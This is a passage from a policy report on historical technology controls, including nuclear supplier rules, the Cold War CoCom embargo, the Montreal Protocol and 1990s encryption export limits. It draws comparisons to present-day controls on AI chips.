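In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

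Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that removing any one would not have saved it. One obstacle was the order of its steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The United States could have stopped after the survey, having learned a great deal and given up very little. Gromyko's plan had the opposite problem, since the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check that other countries weren't building bombs.

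Monitoring was just as difficult. Checks thorough enough to reassure Washington would have given foreigners wide access to Soviet territory, which Stalin saw as a danger in itself. Washington's demand for information also reflected a real need, since the 1949 Soviet test surprised most of its planners. It is hard to think of an inspection scheme that both governments could have accepted.

It's also doubtful that either government wanted a deal. Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials valued the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army in Europe and expected to stay ahead for years. By mid-1946, both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

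The original plan also relied partly on a technically unsound idea, which was to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope that would make it useless for weapons but leave it usable for power. Some scientists, and Groves, objected soon after the plan was published, and the method has never worked as hoped. Without it, safe activities were much harder to distinguish from dangerous ones.

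Zaidi and Dafoe think clearer policymaking would probably not have changed the result. They suggest that a different one would have required very different circumstances, such as rough equality between the two powers in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. They also caution that this is a single case, and that historians know far less about the Soviet side. Still, the problem of sequence seems general. The country in the lead wants to give up its advantage last, and the country behind has little reason to believe the leader will ever do so.

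In the arms race that followed, the world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### Supplying reactors in return for rules

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both built nuclear weapons, even though the United States had withheld the technology from them. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech that December, President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology, and Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow it. Gallagher and colleagues find the reasoning in a National Security Council directive of March 1955: by helping countries build reactors, the United States would learn what they were doing, gain leverage over their policies, and be able to make access conditional on rules against military use or resale. At the time, the Soviet Union was beginning to compete for the same customers.

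The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks nuclear material through a system called *safeguards*. A country declares its material, and inspectors verify that none has gone missing. At first the agency could apply safeguards only when the parties to a deal asked for them, so a country could run an uninspected plant beside an inspected one.

Under the much more demanding Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states that gave up the bomb had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and the nuclear states promised eventual disarmament. Several important countries did not join, including France, a major exporter. A committee of exporting countries chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger agreed on a "trigger list" of goods that they would sell only under safeguards, but members worried that France would take the orders they turned down.

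India's nuclear test in May 1974 exposed the weakness of the early deals. Canada had agreed, before the IAEA existed, to supply India with a research reactor without safeguards. The United States had supplied heavy water, which that type of reactor needs. India made the device with plutonium from the reactor and described the test as peaceful. A few weeks later Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that America's own safeguards had been "lousy".

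### The suppliers organise

Kissinger decided to bring the main exporters together in secret. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reproduces much of the American record. The seven founding members of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Despite the Cold War, the Soviet Union was one of the easier members to recruit. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) calls Soviet inclusion a foregone conclusion, and Kissinger's advisers noted that the Soviet Union had followed non-proliferation norms in its exports.

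France was much harder to persuade. Its officials didn't want to join a cartel of nuclear "haves", but West Germany wouldn't take part without France, and Japan probably wouldn't either, which gave France something like a veto. To get France to take part, Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and meet in confidence. An American official conceded that the result would be a lowest common denominator.

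The group first met in London in April 1975 and agreed on guidelines that November. Buyers of listed nuclear goods had to promise not to use them for explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on them, guard them properly and seek assurances before passing them on. Suppliers also promised "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The rules applied only to exports to countries without nuclear weapons. Britain, for one, had made it a priority to keep the rules from affecting its own status as a nuclear state.

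Two large gaps remained. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted to supply only countries that accepted safeguards on *all* their nuclear facilities (full-scope safeguards), but France refused. The group also left out dual-use industrial equipment. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) draws on newly opened British archives to argue that the NSG wasn't really a working regime until the 1990s. After publishing its guidelines, the full group did not meet again until 1991. France opposed more meetings, partly to avoid offending developing countries, and President Carter's administration had turned its attention to a separate international study of reprocessing.

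### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan showed how much could get through those gaps. In 1977, under American pressure, France withdrew from a contract to build Pakistan a reprocessing plant. This success for the suppliers closed one route to plutonium, but Pakistan was already working on enrichment. In 1974, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had passed on centrifuge designs from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan the next year to run the programme and bought parts through Urenco's suppliers in Europe. According to Stewart, Pakistan had functional centrifuges by 1978.

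Most of what Khan bought was dual-use and therefore not on the suppliers' list. Britain noticed as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices with many industrial uses, and inferred that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. Officials then spent about two years deciding whether to restrict such exports. The Department of Trade worried that restrictions would harm ordinary business. When Britain acted, it had to approach other governments one at a time. It was wary of including the Soviet Union, which might have used the request to draw Pakistan closer. The two blocs could agree on general rules much more easily than on how to treat a particular customer that mattered to their rivalry.

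Khan's network later became a supplier itself. According to Wood and colleagues, the technology that had gone from the Netherlands to Pakistan went on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The network had escaped the suppliers' rules as a buyer, and no agreement among the original exporters could bind it when it began to sell.

The NSG revived after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. France also changed its position and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. That year the group made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports and adopted a dual-use list, closing both gaps some seventeen years after its first guidelines. The group now has 48 members, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Its rules still aren't binding under international law, and members can make exceptions, as they later did for India, whose nuclear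 test had led to the group's creation.

### The centrifuge and Kemp's count

The gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, is the main reason to doubt that export rules can work permanently. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used gaseous diffusion instead and required industry on a scale few countries could match. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison of the two methods by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former State Department adviser.

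| | Oak Ridge diffusion plant, 1945 | Small centrifuge plant, from the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12,000 at the wartime peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
| Size | 44 acres under one roof | A high-school cafeteria |
| Power | Nearly three times Detroit's electricity use | One diesel generator |

The smaller plant could make enough uranium for one bomb a year. In 2014, Kemp estimated that it might cost as little as $20 million. It would also be very hard to detect, so it weakens inspection as well as export control.

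Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, tested whether countries could build centrifuges by themselves. He examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies, and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen national programmes, including those of Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or any material that export controls could block.

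Summaries of the study give slightly different counts. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states with enrichment facilities built them without outside help, and that several of the others could have done the same. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

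His explanation is that the machine stayed the same while everyone's engineering improved. Tools that were state of the art in the 1950s became ordinary workshop equipment. The theory that time favours the target fits this case very well, and the controls could do nothing about it because they covered a design that was already good enough for a bomb. (AI chips differ in this respect, since the best ones keep improving.)

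The count supports only limited conclusions. Some of the countries that developed centrifuges independently, such as Italy and Sweden, were rich and industrialised, so they are a poor guide to what a weaker state could do under an embargo. A team that can build one working centrifuge still has to build many and keep them running together. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by institutions that couldn't manage a research programme, and he accepts that controls can worsen this weakness. He doesn't want to abolish controls, which he thinks still limit access to high-performance centrifuges and to other routes to the bomb.

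### Why there are only nine nuclear states

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kemp's evidence suggests that something other than supply controls explains the low number, though supporters of those controls count it as a success. If twenty countries have had centrifuge technology and only nine have bombs, at least eleven could have got a long way towards a weapon but don't have one now, and export controls can't be what is stopping them today.

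Kemp thinks most of these countries stopped because they had little to gain. Many had close economic and security ties with the United States that a bomb would have put at risk, and they faced no threat serious enough to justify that. He also gives some weight to the norm against nuclear weapons. Jenkins suggests that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty value not having to race their neighbours for a bomb, and that countries starting late may fear being attacked before they finish one. He counts only nine members known or suspected to have pursued secret nuclear activities after joining, and says all but Iraq and Syria gave them up well short of a weapon. This count must leave out North Korea, which joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

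Security ties do not explain every case either. Israel, South Africa and Pakistan all had informal alliances with the United States and built weapons anyway, although South Africa later dismantled its own. An informal alliance seems to reassure a government much less than a firm promise of defence. Firm promises also usually came with the kind of superpower pressure that Coe and Vaynman describe.

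Supply and demand are also hard to separate, because a government's interest in a bomb depends partly on how hard it expects one to be to get. Controls make a bomb more expensive and give other countries more time to discover the programme and respond with threats, bargaining or sabotage. They can also expose a programme that relies on imports. Britain learned of Pakistan's enrichment plans because Pakistan had to buy from abroad. Statistical studies of nuclear assistance and sanctions try to separate these effects across many countries, which case histories can't do.

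Low demand probably explains most of the gap between the number of nuclear states Kennedy feared and the present number. Supply controls mattered in a smaller group of countries that wanted the bomb but had trouble building it, such as Libya and Iraq. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that attempts to deny dual-use technology slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and also encouraged them to develop the technology themselves. They judge that the cooperative arrangements, though often weak, were more successful and easier to sustain. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a related argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could each destroy the other, which gave them a shared interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small.

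## The Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

The Soviet Union belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which aimed its rules at other countries. Western governments also ran a much broader embargo against the Soviet Union itself. It lasted 45 years and covered both computers and the machines that make chips, which makes it the closest precedent for today's controls on China.

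### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949. Its members were Japan and most NATO countries, and Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to 17. *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls CoCom an informal "gentlemen's agreement". It had no treaty, which suited governments that didn't want to advertise their discrimination against Soviet trade.

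Delegates met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. Many of these goods, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery, had both civilian and military uses. Each government then licensed its own exporters. According to Galeev and Sastry in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only the United States also controlled re-exports, meaning what happened to its goods after they reached another country.

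A member could ask for an exception if it could show that a listed item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to be put to military use. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. The sale probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) judged that just a few of these machines could supply all the high-quality bearings that Soviet missile designers needed. An embargo on such machines therefore has to block nearly every one to work.

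### How far behind the Soviet Union was

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He didn't say how much of that lead the controls had caused. In 1981 Philip Hanson, a specialist on the Soviet economy, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped delay their development. The next year the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

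Three later American assessments also estimated the gap: a 1983 intelligence estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*; the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), which was secret at the time; and the Department of Defense's public white paper *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

| Date of estimate | Field | Soviet lag |
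|---|---|---|
| 1978 (Mountain) | Electronics | 2 to 5 years |
| 1983 | Technology for future weapons | About 5 years, but up to 15 in parts of computing |
| March 1985 | General-purpose computers | 3 to more than 10 years, and likely to grow |
| September 1985 | Microelectronics | 4 to 6 years, down from 10 to 12 in the mid-1970s |

A lag of 10 to 12 years in microelectronics in the mid-1970s is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate of a two-to-five-year lead in electronics in 1978, unless he was measuring something else. Estimates of the embargo's effect can't be more precise than estimates of the technology gap.

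The two 1985 documents also give opposite impressions, although the CIA may have written both. In the *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, sent with the unsigned white paper, Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, remarked that the recipient might find the paper's style familiar. Both documents put the Soviet lag in chips at about four to six years (the secret report gives that figure for microprocessors). But the secret report forecast that the American lead would grow, while the public white paper, written to persuade the West to protect its technology, stressed how much the lead had shrunk.

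### Lists that grew

*Hard Then, Harder Now* draws three lessons from CoCom: control lists grow, goods leak, and allies quarrel.

The control lists grew partly because the Soviet economy and military were hard to separate. In 1976 a Pentagon task force recommended controlling the know-how to design and make products more than the products themselves. It wanted controls even on commercial computers, because it believed their widespread use would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. Presidents also restricted exports to punish Soviet conduct, such as the trial of a dissident. Officials had good reason to be overcautious, because members of Congress publicised embarrassing sales, such as that of Western equipment for a factory whose trucks turned up with the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that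 were on sale all over the world.

The lists also shrank at times. Galeev and Sastry note that in the early years they even covered typewriters, but by the 1960s the members had settled on a narrow embargo. CoCom then worked reasonably well, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Western governments later eased the rules on personal computers too, partly because a Soviet agent could buy one in a shop, as Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up* reported. The lists seem to have grown during crises with Moscow and shrunk when tensions eased.

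### Goods that leaked

The white paper uses documents that a Soviet source had passed to the West to describe two large Soviet programmes for acquiring Western technology. In one, weapons designers sent requests to a central Military Industrial Commission, which assigned them to the intelligence services and other collectors. By the early 1980s the commission was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year, and the collectors met about a third of them. The commission set aside roughly half a billion roubles a year for this, about $1.4 billion at the time.

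The other programme bought machinery in bulk for production lines, legally or through front companies. In one year in the early 1970s, it illegally obtained 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 furnaces for treating wafers, among other equipment. By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. According to the white paper, this equipment was responsible for most of the progress in Soviet microelectronics. If that is right, the equipment was a chokepoint, and a tighter embargo would have preserved more of the Western lead.

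According to the CIA, when Soviet engineers had trouble making computer memories for Moscow's missile defence system, trade officials illegally obtained embargoed equipment from a Californian company and shipped it through the Far East and Western Europe. The CIA thought the engineers could probably have solved the problem themselves, but only with more time and resources.

Tighter controls after 1980 may not have helped much. About 70% of the Western items acquired between 1976 and 1980 were under export control, and the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* reports about the same share for the following five years. But the share could have stayed the same even if the total number of items fell or each one became harder or more expensive to get.

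Some companies in allied countries broke the rules knowingly. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. The sale was worth $17 million, according to AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. Galeev and Sastry write that it got past the licensing authorities because Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom didn't restrict, and Norway's trade ministry listed the Norwegian part of the order as spares for a civilian plant. The suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site until 1984.

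The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, which used them to make quieter propellers, and Soviet submarines became much harder for NATO to track. American analysts discovered the propellers in 1987, and an investigation led to the two companies. Toshiba had at first turned the Soviet buyers down, but it changed its mind when it learned that French firms were already selling them similar equipment. France defended that equipment as only "slightly above" CoCom's limits. Once French firms were selling, Toshiba would have lost the order by refusing, without doing much to stop the Soviet navy. The theory of supplier coalitions predicts that embargoes will break down in this way.

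The United States imposed sanctions on both companies. Galeev and Sastry think that this was the only evasion case to provoke a strong American response, and that rivalry with Japan's technology industry was part of the reason.

### Allies that quarrelled

The worst dispute came from American sanctions that went beyond what the allies had agreed. After Poland's government declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union. It also applied them to European companies that had contracts for a Soviet pipeline their own governments supported. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Reagan, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the American rules and fulfil their contracts. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the sanctions barely affected the Soviet Union.

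CoCom's members had accepted limits on military technology for three decades, if sometimes reluctantly, so the pipeline dispute doesn't show that allies will always resist an embargo. They objected when the United States tried to use its control over technology for wider foreign policy aims, at their expense.

### Would the gap have existed anyway?

The Soviet Union never caught up in computing, and some writers give the embargo much of the credit. Marks (2023) argues in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that export controls played a critical role in the West's victory. Galeev and Sastry also say that CoCom worked, despite its leaks. The embargo's effect is hard to judge, however, because the Soviet economy made poor use of technology even when it could get it.

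The CIA's secret 1985 report lists nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computers, and the embargo is not one of them. The reasons include rigid central planning, secrecy between institutes, managers with no incentive to take risks, and officials who feared that computers would weaken their control of information.

One of the report's examples is a factory in Yerevan that a Japanese company built to make plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory. The company handed it over in December 1976, with enough documentation for Soviet engineers to build copies. The factory could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, under 5% of capacity. The CIA attributed this to the poor quality of Soviet metals. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

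The Soviet bloc did little better with complete computers. It based a family of machines on IBM's designs, but *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) found that it struggled to keep them running. One institute in Uzbekistan put its computer in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated and worked three hours a day instead of fifteen. A repair that took days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. Goodman thought that by 1979 the country was making more computers than it could support, but he had little information about military sites, which probably got better service.

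Soviet agencies also competed for the same smuggled goods. Galeev and Sastry report from Soviet archives that a truck factory, arms plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. Ministries and intelligence departments often outbid one another, which wasted money and made it harder to send computers where they were most useful. According to the CIA, high-priority military and civilian projects still had enough computers while other users faced shortages, as Olson's theory would predict, but the bidding suggests that allocating the computers was slow and expensive.

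In chemicals, by comparison, the Soviet Union did import a great deal of Western equipment, but Hanson found that it still didn't become self-sufficient. At one plant, managers made the British suppliers change the instruction "open valve A" to "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise".

The embargo's effect is still hard to separate from that of these weaknesses. Goodman attributes much of the lag to a Soviet decision to keep its distance from the international computer industry. But Cappiello argues in *Minding the Gap* (2010) that Western controls shaped Soviet technology policy in the 1960s, so some of that distance may have been a response to the embargo. Poor absorption may also have made the embargo more effective, because a country that can't copy a machine has to keep importing it, and an embargo can block each import. The CIA expected that complete factories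 or detailed production know-how from abroad would narrow particular gaps, at least for a while. The embargo probably added some years, in some fields, to a gap that would have existed anyway, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

### How much carries over to China

CoCom shows that a coalition can hold together for decades without a treaty, and that a determined government can still smuggle in enough equipment to build an industry. But it is a single case, with no freely trading Soviet Union for comparison, so it can't be used to predict how much delay export controls would cause elsewhere. It is also evidence only about holding back a rival, since CoCom's members never tried to slow their own computer industries, whose rapid progress did much to keep the Soviet Union behind.

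Several conditions that helped CoCom are missing today. Its members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, whereas the countries that supply chip technology disagree about how much of a threat China is. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10% of the members' total trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, while the United States has negotiated its recent controls with one government at a time.

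CoCom's successor shows how much the embargo had depended on a shared enemy. The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1996 a larger group formed the Wassenaar Arrangement. It has 42 participating countries, including Russia, and isn't aimed at any particular country. Members share a control list and exchange information, but each decides for itself what to export. Russia has since obstructed updates to the list, and China isn't a member.

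China is also much better than the Soviet Union was at absorbing foreign technology, as its solar panel and battery industries show. This should make any delay shorter. The Hoover Institution's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* partly disagrees, arguing that organisational problems similar to the Soviet ones hinder innovation in China.

The main reason to expect more from today's controls is that far fewer companies make the tools for advanced chips than made most goods on CoCom's lists. *Hard Then, Harder Now* replies that advanced technology was also concentrated among the United States and its allies during the Cold War. That is true, but it was much less concentrated in a few companies. French firms could supply machines similar to Toshiba's, whereas ASML has no rival in EUV lithography. EUV machines are also huge and depend on ASML for maintenance, so they would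 be much harder to smuggle and keep running than a milling machine. Finished chips are easier to smuggle because they are small enough to carry in a shoebox.

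## Three contrasting cases: ozone-destroying gases, encryption and satellites

How well a control works depends heavily on the kind of technology it covers, as three cases from the 1980s and 1990s show. Governments phased out ozone-destroying gases, which come from large chemical plants. The United States restricted exports of encryption, which is mostly software and costs nothing to copy. It also restricted exports of satellites, which are hard to build, though European companies could build them too.

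### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) don't burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine breaks down ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and one chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by about 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase it out completely.

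CFC production was concentrated among fewer than half a dozen major producers, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). The largest, the American company DuPont, had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. These companies were also best able to invent replacements, so governments needed their help as well as their compliance.

DuPont had resisted regulation since 1974. During the 1970s American consumers and regulators turned against CFCs in aerosols, and as a result American producers had too much capacity and lost an estimated 20% of the world market. European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. According to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the decade and then stopped. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, and nobody would buy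 them while CFCs were legal.

In 1986 DuPont's scientists concluded that continued growth in CFC production would deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Its managers also expected strict American regulation, and that September the company publicly supported international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit was a large part of the reason. The main CFCs had become cheap commodities with thin margins. DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors, but only governments could create that market. The higher price would hardly affect refrigerator makers, because CFCs were a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator.

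DuPont said it was following the science. In March 1988, within days of a scientific panel's finding that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, it called for a total phase-out, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported. By then it had both scientific and commercial reasons to do so, and it's hard to tell which were decisive. But DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while America's Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. It also backed the treaty partly because it feared a stricter American law, so the American government's willingness to restrict its own largest producer also mattered.

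Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, disputes the many accounts that attribute the treaty's success to substitutes already being available. She compared research on CFC substitutes with research on molecules that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone. In an earlier version of the paper, she found that after the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. Maxwell and Briscoe, however, say that producers had identified several alternatives by the early 1980s.

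Both can be right, because chemists can identify a molecule long before a company can sell it. In 1988 company officials thought that alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Thirteen producers from around the world pooled their safety testing, and DuPont's spending on substitutes rose from over $30 million in 1988 to over $45 million in 1989. Instead of waiting, some electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. So governments didn't need a finished substitute before they acted, but it probably helped that chemists had good reason to expect one.

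The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Its trade rules, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) as *Article 4*, required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs. A non-member could escape the bans by proving that it met the treaty's limits. Under this system of conditional access, a CFC producer outside the treaty lost customers, whereas a supplier that breaks a coalition's embargo normally gains them.

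Trade bans alone might have driven poorer countries, whose CFC use was growing fast, to build their own CFC plants. These countries argued that they hadn't caused the problem, since rich countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to pay for much of the transition through a new Multilateral Fund. By 2025 they had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had approved $4.49 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. It has financed projects in 144 countries. The total approved over 35 years is less than two years of CFC sales at the 1988 level of $2.7 billion a year, ignoring inflation.

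By 2022 the world had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to UNEP (2022). The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, although one year's hole is weak evidence of a trend. The substitutes were more harmful than producers had hoped. One group still damages ozone slightly, while the other, hydrofluorocarbons, does not damage ozone but warms the climate. Governments later had to amend the treaty to limit hydrofluorocarbons.

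### How scientists caught a violation from the air

According to countries' reports to the treaty's secretariat, CFC production had ended by the start of 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment would keep leaking CFC-11, one of the most common types, but its concentration in the air should still have fallen faster and faster. Instead, the decline had slowed by 2013.

A factsheet from NOAA (2021), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, explains how researchers worked out why. Two networks measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world. Scientists know roughly how long the gas survives in the atmosphere, so they can use the change in its concentration to calculate how much is being emitted. This gave them total global emissions but didn't show where the gas was coming from.

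*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan to look for the source. When a polluted plume reached either station, the researchers used wind data to trace where the air had been. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40% to 60% of the worldwide rise.

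| CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| The elevated years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

*Blowing It* (2018), a report by the campaign group the Environmental Investigation Agency, presented evidence from investigators on the ground that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Executives described this as common practice. A Chinese industry association replied that using CFC-11 on any significant scale was impossible.

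China's environment ministry checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018 and found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten. It also destroyed two illegal production sites and seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas, according to *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The seized gas amounted to less than half a percent of one year's extra emissions, so inspectors either missed most of the producers or frightened them into stopping. The penalties were mild. In the first Chinese prosecution, a company that had used 850 tonnes over three years lost about $300,000 in fines and confiscated profits, and one employee went to jail for ten months, according to EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*.

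Emissions from eastern China were nevertheless back to their old level by 2019. Exposure was probably a large part of the reason, but some of the decline may have come before scientists first announced the violation in 2018. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) also tracked CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11, and carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Emissions of both fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018.

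The episode is still the best example in this report of outsiders detecting a secret violation without entering the country. The announcement came about five years after the extra emissions began, but the delay mattered little for ozone. NOAA expects the extra CFC-11 to add less than 2.5% to the atmospheric chlorine that comes from long-lived gases. A five-year delay would matter much more with a technology that changes every few months.

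The monitoring also has large gaps. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the worldwide fall in emissions by 2019, and nobody knows where the rest came from, because few stations are near other possible sources. The treaty still allows carbon tetrachloride as an ingredient for other chemicals, which makes illegal use harder to detect. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region emitted about 7,600 tonnes of it a year, more than a decade after the deadline for ending the uses that release it. The Multilateral Fund has set aside $9.25 million for pilot projects in regional monitoring. But the WMO warned in September 2026 that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

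### Encryption

American law had classified encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, since 1954. This made sense while governments and armies were almost the only users. By the 1990s banks, software companies and online shops needed encryption too, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to keep strong encryption from spreading.

The government's main tool was a limit on key length. An encryption program scrambles a message with a secret number, the key, and an eavesdropper who knows the method can try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. For most of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were at most 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can try them all in 18 minutes. With 56 bits the same search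 takes more than two years, and with 128 bits it takes far longer than the age of the universe.

Fixed limits become outdated as computers improve. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that time the government was only just starting to allow 56-bit exports more freely. American limits on exports of powerful computers had the same weakness. Lewis, a critic of export controls, recalls in his essay *H200* that a performance threshold for computers and chips kept falling out of date in the 1990s. Buyers could also get round it by combining several chips below the limit.

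The bigger problem was that foreigners could write encryption software themselves. The mathematics had been public since the 1970s, when American researchers published the methods behind most modern internet encryption. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. The count shows that foreign buyers who wanted strong encryption could find it, though not how many people used these products or how well they worked.

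American software also leaked abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread over the internet. Supporters later printed PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. The export rules covered software but not printed books, so supporters could legally take the book to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages back into a computer.

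The government also tried a form of conditional access. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption while the government kept a copy of each key to use with a court order. Companies, scientists and civil liberties groups objected, and foreign customers had reason to refuse a telephone whose keys the US government held. The administration had abandoned the chip by 1996.

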